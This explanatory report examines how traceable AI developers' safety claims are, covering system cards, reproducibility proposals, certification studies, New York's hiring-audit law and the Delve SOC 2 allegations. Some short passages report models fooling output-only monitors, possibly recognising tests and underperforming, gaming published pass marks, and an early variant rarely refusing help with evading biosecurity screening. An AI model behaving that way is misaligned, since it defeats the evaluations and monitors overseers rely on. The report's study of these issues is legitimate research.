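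The documents tend to follow the same sequence. The developer summarizes its results as a score or label, links it to its own safety policy, shows selected tables and outside assessments, and then presents the release as acceptable under that policy.

A reader who saw only OpenAI's "medium" overall risk rating for GPT-4o wouldn't know how close it was to "low". The overall rating was the model's highest score in any category, and that score was for persuasion. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its thresholds in advance and tested text and voice separately. Voice was rated low risk, while text "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The rating for the whole model therefore depended on a narrow result for one kind of output.

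That reader couldn't look up the threshold in the current policy either. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. The reader would have to find the older version to trace the GPT-4o claim.

Samadi prefers documents that show how uncertainty affected a decision. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections. In the o1 card, OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on risk and that the released model might differ from the near-final one it had tested. Meta reported that Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk was probably high before safeguards and acceptable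 after them. Readers can therefore see that the safety claim depends on the safeguards and know which evidence to ask for.

The safety claim about Gemini 3 Pro is harder to trace to its evidence. Google DeepMind's short model card states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but the definitions of those levels and the reasons for that conclusion are in a separate report.

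This is one person's qualitative reading, and no second reader checked it. Samadi has also published a scoring method in which a reader rates a claim from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, for a maximum total of 100. Safeguards and remaining risk carry the most weight. If one reader rated a claim one point higher than another reader did in every category, their totals would differ by 25. So Samadi's work better shows how claims become detached from their evidence than how often this happens.

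### What a reader would need

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) list what an outsider would need to check a claim. (NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences.) They count a statement as a safety claim if its authors use it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls on one side of a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. A score alone doesn't count. They describe five main types of safety claim.

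| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs | What developers usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on the HarmBench test | Prompts, scoring rules, judging procedure, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of alignment training | Training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test procedure, the model before training | Reward model and test procedure |
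| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with CBRN weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring rules | A clear method, and access for outsiders |

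The last column is the team's judgement, not a count, and it doesn't fit every case. For instance, anyone can download HarmBench's prompts, so a reader of the first claim would mostly lack the scoring details.

Vishwarupe and colleagues see an "evidential inversion", in which claims are harder to check when more depends on them. For example, researchers who report a result on a standard image recognition test usually release the code, the model and the test set, but a developer that concludes its model poses no systemic risk may release almost nothing that a reader could trace.

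Part of this has an innocent explanation, since publishing a test of weapons knowledge, unlike a test of image recognition, might help somebody build a weapon. But developers also leave out the instructions to raters and the reasons for thresholds, which would seldom help an attacker. The problem remains even when a developer cooperates. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes evaluated the model themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues still found that important sections of the risk report were redacted and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety results.

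Rerunning a test doesn't always reveal its errors. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered harmful requests with text that sounded harmful but wasn't, which fooled every tested monitor that reads only outputs. An outsider who reran such a test with the same monitor would get the same misleading score. A chemist who could read the answers would be more likely to notice that they were harmless, so publishing outputs can be more useful than publishing code.

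The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, including their data, computing power and safety work. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in its 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, and that six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This overlap matters for safety claims because a model that saw a test's harmful prompts during training may refuse them but still answer similar ones. The average score is a poor guide to whether any one safety claim can be traced, because a company could raise its score by publishing unrelated information, such as its energy use.

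### The same gaps in research on safety cases

A safety case should avoid many of these problems, because its purpose is to link claims to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by researchers at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and the University of Ottawa, reviews 112 studies to see how well authors link the two.

The team searched four digital libraries, which returned 1,235 papers, and found 807 more by following citations from nine papers they already knew. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria left 77. They followed references from 41 of these to find another 46. That made 123, and they dropped 11 for low quality, leaving 112. At least two researchers checked each selection decision.

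They found three recurring weaknesses:

- Authors often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without stating whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe.
- Authors are inconsistent about the quality and traceability of evidence. Many describe red-teaming or an audit but not how recent it was, how much it covered, whether the testers were independent, or which claim it supports.
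- At most 10% of the studies, or about 11 of them, link claims to monitoring after release and to what somebody should do if the monitoring finds a problem.

Only the finding on monitoring includes a number. The others use only words like "frequently" and "many", so they don't show how common the weaknesses are.

The review covers published literature, not companies' private safety cases, which might be better or worse. An academic who proposes a template has less reason to describe monitoring than a company with millions of users, so the 10% may understate what companies do. The team also stopped collecting papers in August 2025 and kept several that aren't about AI because later work builds on them. Still, developers who learn to write safety cases from this literature will find few examples that keep linking claims to evidence after release.

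### What a strict audit looks like

Most of these studies leave a lot to the reader's judgement. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited a narrower kind of claim under stricter rules. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then announce that the smaller model is practically as good as the original. These claims concern quality, not safety, but like threshold claims they consist of a test, a result, and a statement that the result is close enough.

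Two versions of a model can have similar scores but get different questions right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions, averaging over five runs of the compression. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.66% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. The first version alone was right on 9.12% and the second alone on 8.54%, so these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall scores.

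To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as negligible. This is called the margin. If *d* is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, and *m* is the margin, Singh's formula for the number of questions needed is

*n* = 6.183 × *d* / *m*²

Singh describes this as enough for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the two models are equally accurate, with a 5% risk of confirming it wrongly when the true difference is as large as the margin. The chance is about 60%, because the test has to rule out a difference in both directions. To get an 80% chance, the constant 6.183 must be replaced with 8.56. With *d* = 0.1766 and a margin of two points, *n* is 2,730 by Singh's formula and about 3,780 with the larger constant. The comparison used 1,000 questions, which is too few by either calculation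 to support a claim of equivalence, although the models may well be equivalent.

Singh set the audit's written rules on 15 July 2026, before calculating whether any claim's test was large enough. The rules specified three kinds of source to search (papers on compression methods, official model cards, and documents from software vendors) and the wording that would count as a claim. Singh included all 17 claims that fitted the rules, which prevented him or her from picking bad examples. A later check found that one recorded quotation didn't appear in its source. Somebody had composed it from a table cell, so Singh excluded it.

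Two language model sessions extracted the details of each claim, the second without access to the first one's answers, and a human resolved the differences. Singh points out that this stops one session from copying the other but doesn't make them independent, since both may have the same blind spots.

| Finding | Claims, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Stated a margin in advance | 0 |
| Released answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
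| Released such answers for other tasks only | 3 |
| Reported too little, or the wrong kind of result, for Singh's calculation | 5 |
| Had a test large enough for a two-point margin, by Singh's formula | 10 |
| Had a test that might be too small, depending on an assumption | 1 |

The doubtful claim came from a test with 1,838 questions. Singh estimated that the test needed 2,010, assuming that 13% of answers changed. By the same formula, 1,838 questions were enough if fewer than about 11.9% of answers changed, but the source doesn't give the actual percentage. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence, every test would need nearly 40% more questions than the formula gives. This test would then be too small whether 13% or 11.9% of answers changed, and some of the other ten tests might also be too small.

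So a reader can't fully check any of these claims, though by Singh's formula most of the tests described in enough detail to assess were big enough. Singh calls none of the claims false and thinks several are very probably true. A claim is unsupported if the published evidence doesn't establish it, but calling it false requires evidence that the model is worse. Critics of AI companies sometimes treat a lack of support as proof that a claim is false. Companies can make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of contrary evidence as support.

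Frozen rules still need interpretation. Singh's count of claims with tests that looked too small went from one to five, then to four, then back to one. The rules required using a claim's own margin where it stated one, but for a while Singh treated each source's largest reported difference as a margin. Singh corrected this in a dated amendment and published the history. Without that history, readers would have seen only the final count, or only the most striking one.

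Singh's standard applies to any comparison between two similar models, including some safety claims. OpenAI reported in its November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehaved in 50 of 1,000 scenarios. A customer who had built safeguards around the old model's failures would need to know whether the new model failed in the same 50, and couldn't tell from the two totals.

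### Following one claim from a November system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also rates Astra and Sol as High for biological and chemical capabilities. A High rating is a warning, but it also implies that the models fall short of Critical, the level above. That implied reassurance is the claim worth tracing to its evidence, because a false reassurance would do more harm than a false warning.

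OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines a Critical threshold. Roughly, a model meets it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it could make a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Readers can look up this definition, but it doesn't include a test score, so somebody has to decide what result would meet it.

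The card has separate sections for OpenAI's own evaluations for High, its evaluations for Critical, and assessments that are only informational, so a reader can see which tests OpenAI thinks bear on which threshold. Mowshowitz reports slightly lower results on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't", partly because he worries that models may recognise a test and underperform.

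*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of three newer tests. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that its result will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who hadn't yet shared them publicly. Keeping the results private improves the test because the model can't have read the answers, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the experiments were hard or relevant to weapons.

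Bio-Probe is also small, with 21 items. If a model got 15 of them right (a hypothetical score), the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 50% to 86%, which ranges from chance to a level a biologist might find useful. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, which suits a test of this size.

Another exploratory test, EUREKA-Bench, measures the accuracy and novelty of methods the model invents for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores the two separately. A third test, designed by the research group Sequitur, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra can carry out by itself, with three harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones. This task is close to the part of the Critical definition about working without human help. To use the result as evidence about that threshold, OpenAI would need reasons to think that success in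 a simulation with harmless organisms predicts success in a real laboratory with dangerous ones.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides evidence from outside OpenAI. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested several variants, including one without biological safeguards, and found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability.

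This supports the claim that Astra is still below Critical if the earlier models were too. Tracing the claim therefore means checking those models' ratings and the evidence for them.

SecureBio also found that in an early variant with the outer filters switched off, the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models. Within weeks, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with full safeguards had refused them throughout. Test results from the early variant would therefore have been misleading about how often the later one refused.

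The rating was a judgement rather than the result of any single test. Samadi explains that under OpenAI's framework, staff compile the results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, and that the decision reflects a "holistic" view of all the evidence and how sound the methods were. OpenAI described a similar judgement in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. The experts' reasons are also evidence, but readers can't weigh them without seeing them.

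| Step | What a reader can find | Where the public trace stops |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The definitions of High and Critical | The framework gives no score that would count as Critical |
| OpenAI's tests | Descriptions, sorted by the threshold they bear on | The 21 unpublished results behind Bio-Probe |
| SecureBio's tests | A report with results, methods and limitations | Nobody else can repeat the tests on the variant without safeguards, which OpenAI hasn't released |
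| Judgement | The rating, and the procedure for reaching it | The advisory group's deliberations |

This is a good trace by the standards of the documents Samadi read. A reader can follow it to real tests and an independent report, and nothing in them contradicts the rating. But the company judged internally that those tests supported "High and not Critical". The implied claim is plausible, but the public evidence alone doesn't establish it.

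Anthropic's cards include similar judgements. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but fell short of the next threshold, CB-2. A model meets CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty", which helps keep readers from assuming the model is far below the threshold. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also said what evidence would have changed its mind.

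With Anthropic's newest models, a reader also has to check which product a claim is about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Evidence about the model's abilities is relevant to both products, but a test of Fable's safeguards provides little evidence about Mythos.

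### Why developers withhold evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A criminal could use a list of successful jailbreaks the day it was published. A detailed test of weapons knowledge might contain the knowledge it tests for. Competitors could copy a reward model or a training recipe that cost millions of dollars to develop. And a test loses its value if its questions end up in the next model's training data.

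OpenAI's framework reserves the right to redact or summarise test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. Because one clause covers both reasons, a reader who finds a gap can't tell whether OpenAI withheld the information to prevent harm or to keep it from competitors. Labelling each redaction with its reason would take the company very little effort. Samadi's scoring method encourages this by giving partial credit to a developer that explains what it withheld and why, and little or none to one that doesn't mention the matter.

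Developers withhold more information than safety concerns and trade secrets justify. The danger of publishing jailbreaks is no reason to omit how many there were, who wrote them, or how many attempts each attacker had. Developers can also define "low risk" without revealing trade secrets about training.

Habit probably explains some of the rest. The claims in Singh's audit mostly concern ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, where security is no obstacle to publishing the evidence. The answers to a few thousand questions would fit in a file of a few megabytes, yet none of the 16 sources released the answers for the tasks it made claims about. If developers don't publish evidence that is harmless and easy to share, danger can't be the whole reason they don't publish evidence about safety.

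### What disclosure would settle the matter

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on how much access outsiders have to its evidence. If anyone can rerun the test, the claim gets full weight. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine it, the claim gets strong but qualified support. If no outsider can examine the evidence, authors may mention the claim as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

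They propose this rule for conference papers, but developers publish system cards on their own websites, where no conference can reject them. Customers and journalists could still apply the rule when they read a card. The rule is strict, because some true claims will depend on evidence too dangerous to show even to a panel. A developer in that position would have to find a safer test that supports the claim, or make a weaker claim.

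A reader could judge the support for most claims from a short list: the model version and tools, whether the safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the score, and the threshold score that would have changed the decision. When a test is harmless, the developer can also publish the individual answers. This information doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place, which depends on how much risk to accept.

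OpenAI's explanation of GPT-6.2's biological rating would benefit most from stating, for each Critical-level test, what result would have made the company unwilling to rule Critical out. A page on how the advisory group weighed conflicting results would also help, and neither addition would teach anyone to make a weapon.

The developer would also have to show that it chose these scores before it saw the results. If it published them in advance, a model that came across them in training could aim just below them. Singh's audit suggests a way to avoid this. It recorded a digital fingerprint of the list of claims, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so that readers could check that the list was the one frozen before the verdicts. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its pass marks before testing and the pass marks themselves on the day of release. Readers could then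 confirm that nobody had changed them in between.

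## Whether conformity goes with better safety

A customer can trace a certificate back to a competent audit and still not know whether certified companies are safer than others. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA raise the same question about the software in aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. Regulators accept such software largely because it conforms to a standard such as DO-178C, but researchers have little evidence that the standards work. Graydon and Holloway call this an experiment because engineers build the software first and find out later whether it was safe, and unplanned because few people collect the data needed to learn from the result.

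Part of the difficulty is deciding what "work" means. A workshop the two organised in 2014 produced four main definitions, which the table applies to AI through examples.

| A standard works if | What that might look like for AI |
|---|---|
| It limits the uncertainty about whether a system is safe | Few systems that pass turn out to have serious faults |
| Developers who use it avoid or catch particular mistakes | Fewer companies run hacking tests on a network that is secretly connected to the internet |
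| It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Engineers who read it learn to test for attacks they hadn't heard of |
| Assessors can use it as leverage | An assessor withholds a certificate until the developer fixes a dangerous design |

A standard could succeed by one definition and fail by another. Engineers might learn a great deal from it while dangerous systems still pass.

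Many software standards also aim at correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements specify, but correct software can still be dangerous. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's computers, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes, even if every component meets its specification.

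### Why a good record doesn't settle it

People who defend standards often point to the safety record of industries that use them, especially aviation. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because careful developers may both follow standards and build safe software, without the standards causing the safety. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

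This kind of selection can produce a large false effect. Suppose 100 careful factories have two accidents a year each, and 100 careless ones have ten. Certification changes nothing, but 80 of the careful factories and 20 of the careless ones get certified. The certified factories will average 3.6 accidents a year and the others 8.4, so certification will seem to cut accidents by 57%.

Certification can reduce security incidents even as reported incidents rise, because staff may also get better at noticing them. Suppose a company has 20 security incidents a year and notices five. Certification halves its incidents to ten, but its staff now notice nine of them, so reported incidents nearly double.

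Serious failures are also rare, as with accidents on oil platforms. If one company in 100 has a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 certified companies and 4,700 uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

### Accidents and pollution

Researchers have dealt with some of these problems in fields where certification is older. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used certifiers' records and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell about another 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces.

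A customer choosing a supplier benefits from both effects, because it doesn't matter to the customer why certified suppliers are safer. A regulator who wants to make the standard compulsory can expect at most the 20%, and companies that conform unwillingly may achieve less. Employers also keep the injury records, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in how they record injuries.

The benefits are smaller for ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management rather than safety. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted it. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters were also far more likely to stay in business, so a certificate can go with a more successful company without indicating much about safety.

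The most instructive results come from Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. For most of the period studied, companies judged their own conformity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published two studies of the programme in 2013, both of which accounted for companies choosing whether to join. They found that plants in the programme had about 69% fewer accidents than they would otherwise have had, but released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity.

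This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people who live nearby. The European Commission's scientists had a similar worry about international AI standards. A company that conforms to such a standard might get better at preventing the theft of its models while its hiring tool goes on rejecting good applicants, and a single measure of "safety" would not show the difference.

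### Real and symbolic adoption

Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their toxic emissions more on average than uncertified ones. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found, however, that certified facilities differed: those that had put the standard thoroughly into daily practice went on to perform better than those that had done so superficially.

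An outsider can't see that difference on the certificate and has to rely on the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how reliable auditors are in an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%.

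The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants and paid the auditors from a central fund. They sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants audited this way also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

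Both groups faced the same pollution limits, so the difference came from how the audits worked. If a study finds no benefit from an AI standard, weak audits might therefore be the reason. Pollution is much easier to check than AI safety, because anyone with the right instrument can repeat the measurement.

### Certificates and security breaches

The most favourable figure in computer security comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme built on five basic controls, such as installing updates promptly. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. The figure compares organisations that chose the scheme with those that didn't, so selection could explain much of the difference, as with the careful factories.

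There is some reason to think the effect is real, though. In 2015, Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and judged that the scheme's controls would wholly or partly block nearly all of them. This result applies to properly installed controls, and it doesn't show how many certified companies have installed them properly.

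The payment card industry has made a bolder claim for its security standard, PCI DSS. Verizon, which investigates breaches, wrote in 2015 that in ten years it had not found one company that was fully compliant when it was breached. But investigators look much harder after a breach than auditors do before one, and almost any company will have a fault somewhere. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards. If a breach is taken as proof that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count against the standard.

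Certified organizations can behave worse than uncertified ones. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was fairly easy to get and most useful to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

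To look for symbolic adoption, Angst and colleagues (2017) matched data on over 5,000 American hospitals with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches. It helped more in hospitals that the researchers classed as substantive adopters than in those they classed as symbolic. They inferred these classes from traits such as size, age and ownership, without observing how staff used the technology, so the labels may partly reflect a hospital's money or skill.

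### New York's law on hiring algorithms

AI rules have a much shorter record. In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post the report publicly and tell applicants about the tool.

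The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76. American employers treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and conform to this law, although it might violate others.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody outside the other 373 employers can know whether they were breaking the law by not posting an audit, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore require an audit from only one of two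 employers that use identical software. Other employers may use no such tool at all.

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Researchers can't tell how many employers don't comply, because they can count only those that have shown they do.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may well have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The penalty for not publishing could reach $547,500 a year in theory, while a discrimination case could cost far more. So the published audits can't show what hiring algorithms in New York are like or whether the law has made hiring fairer.

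Enforcement of the law depends on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had received two complaints in two years, and only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

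The auditors also checked the department's reviews of employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one problem and the auditors found 17 possible violations. The department's low count was therefore poor evidence that employers complied, though the auditors' 17 violations were not confirmed. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The department therefore faced the problem of null compliance too, even though it has more power than a student investigator.

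Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. Better enforcement may produce more audit reports. To find out whether it produces fairer hiring, researchers would need a list of every tool in use, including those employers consider exempt.

### The Delve affair

All these studies assume that an auditor did at least some auditing. In March 2026 an anonymous former client of Delve, a start-up that sold software for obtaining security certificates, alleged that auditors often did none for Delve's customers.

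Most of the allegation concerns SOC 2 reports, which American technology companies show their customers. For each report, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

#### The allegation

In *Delve*, the former client DeepDelver (2026) analysed 494 SOC 2 reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The same sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of them, and the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. All 259 Type II reports gave the same results for the same tests, and all omitted the same word from the sentence stating that there had been no security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the company being audited had supplied a description of itself.

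DeepDelver also alleged that Delve gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that audit firms signed the reports without real checks.

#### The denial

Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors, not Delve, were responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). AIChief's *Delve accused of fake compliance deception* quotes the company as saying that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence.'" In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. He also apologised to customers, writing that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company offered free repeat audits, removed some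 audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work.

#### What the authorities have said

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, posted a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name the vendor, and it announces an inquiry, not a finding. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but that was a business decision and proves nothing about the audits.

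In May the AICPA issued guidance to accountants who review other accountants' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm's audits don't meet professional standards when the firm fails to tailor them to each client and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The guidance didn't mention Delve, and establishing whether Delve's auditors did this would require evidence about their work.

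#### How strong the evidence is

The shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud, since compliance companies commonly give clients standard wording. The shared results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports state that the client made no significant change to key staff or their roles during the period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. If even one company in ten makes such a change in three months, the chance that none of 259 did is about one in 700 billion. Somebody almost certainly copied that result from a template.

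But Delve says the leaked reports were drafts. An auditor could in principle have received a draft with the usual results filled in, tested everything, and corrected any errors before signing. To check this, an investigator would compare the drafts with the signed reports and read the auditors' working papers. If the auditors tested the controls, their papers should record what they examined and when, and at least some of the 259 results should differ in the signed reports.

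### The link that would have failed

Suppose the allegation is true, and a customer of one of these companies traces the claim "we are SOC 2 compliant". The claim leads to a report, then to an auditor's opinion, and then to a list of tests with their results. All of these exist and match the claim, but the trace fails at the next step because nobody performed the tests. If the client's evidence was also invented, the records describe events that never happened.

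The security controls might still be in place. Scape, a Delve customer, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve and that only their verification was in doubt. But a customer who relied on the report would have no more reason to believe the controls existed than if Scape had never been audited.

Tracing a single report back wouldn't reveal that it was copied, since a copied report looks complete until someone compares it with another. The AICPA's guidance therefore tells reviewers who suspect a firm to compare several of its audits, often about five. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of those reports about 81% of the time. Customers usually can't make this comparison because they see only their own supplier's report, shared in confidence.

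### A study that would settle it for AI

A convincing study of an AI standard would have to prevent careful companies from selecting themselves into the certified group. Researchers could recruit 600 companies that sell or use AI hiring tools and want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They would choose 300 at random to begin at once, with help and funding, and ask the other 300 to wait 18 months. Because all 600 want the certificate and are assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally careful at the start.

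Outside testers would look for faults in the tools, because there are too few companies to compare counts of serious incidents. They would run the same tests on every tool without knowing which companies had started. They could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, or report a fault and time the company's fix. If testers found a serious fault in 30% of the waiting companies' tools and 20% of the others', about 290 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three days per tool, eight testers could finish in about a year.

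Researchers would have to compare the original groups, including companies that dropped out or failed the audit. Otherwise the certified group would lose its worst members and look better for that reason alone. Before seeing any test results, researchers should also measure how thoroughly each company had adopted the standard. They should assign auditors at random for half of the certified group, as in Gujarat. They could then tell whether a disappointing result came from the standard, from companies that adopted it only on paper, or from lenient auditors.

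The data would have to include:

- the date and scope of each certificate, who issued it, and every failed or abandoned audit
- the version of each tool and how many applicants it handled
- test results from before the study began
- every known incident, with who discovered it and how

Companies won't readily give researchers this data because they fear lawsuits and competitors. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker that would collect it, remove the names and pass it on under agreed terms.

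There are too few frontier developers for an experiment of this kind, but researchers could still test conditions that a standard needs to work. With a developer's consent, they might hide ten known faults in its records and systems, such as a former employee's working account or a missing test report, and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors found only two, that would be a good reason to doubt the certificate. Finding all ten would show that they can catch the faults researchers thought to plant, but it wouldn't be enough to show that certified developers release safer models.

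Some of this work is urgent for Europe's new standards, because many providers will probably adopt EN 18286 before the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Researchers who want to know whether the providers' systems improve have to test them before adoption.

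## Whether reviewers can tell strong support from weak

Someone has to judge whether the evidence for a safety claim is good enough. Some researchers hope to make these judgements more reliable by assigning a probability to each step of an argument and calculating how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

### Ten links at 95%

Suppose a safety claim depends on ten links, and a reviewer thinks each is 95% likely to hold. If the links are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A reviewer who checks the links one at a time and is satisfied with each may not notice the roughly 40% chance that at least one is broken.

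Links in a safety case are rarely independent. In the cyber claim, for example, several depend on the engineers having drawn out the model's full ability. In the table, every link stays at 95% and only the relationship between the links changes.

| How the ten links are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 50% |
| They are independent | 60% |
| All need one shared assumption, which is 97% likely, and are otherwise independent | 79% |
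| All need one shared assumption, which is 95% likely, and nothing else can go wrong | 95% |

Shared assumptions therefore help a chain of links but make backup evidence less useful. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of giving false reassurance. If they are independent, both give false reassurance only 1% of the time. If both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and both give false reassurance whenever that assumption is false, they do so together more than 5% of the time. Adding a third test that fails under the same assumption can't bring the chance that all three give false reassurance below 5%.

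A claim can be true without good support, so none of these figures is the probability that the claim is true. If the links together establish the claim, the calculation gives a minimum for that probability.

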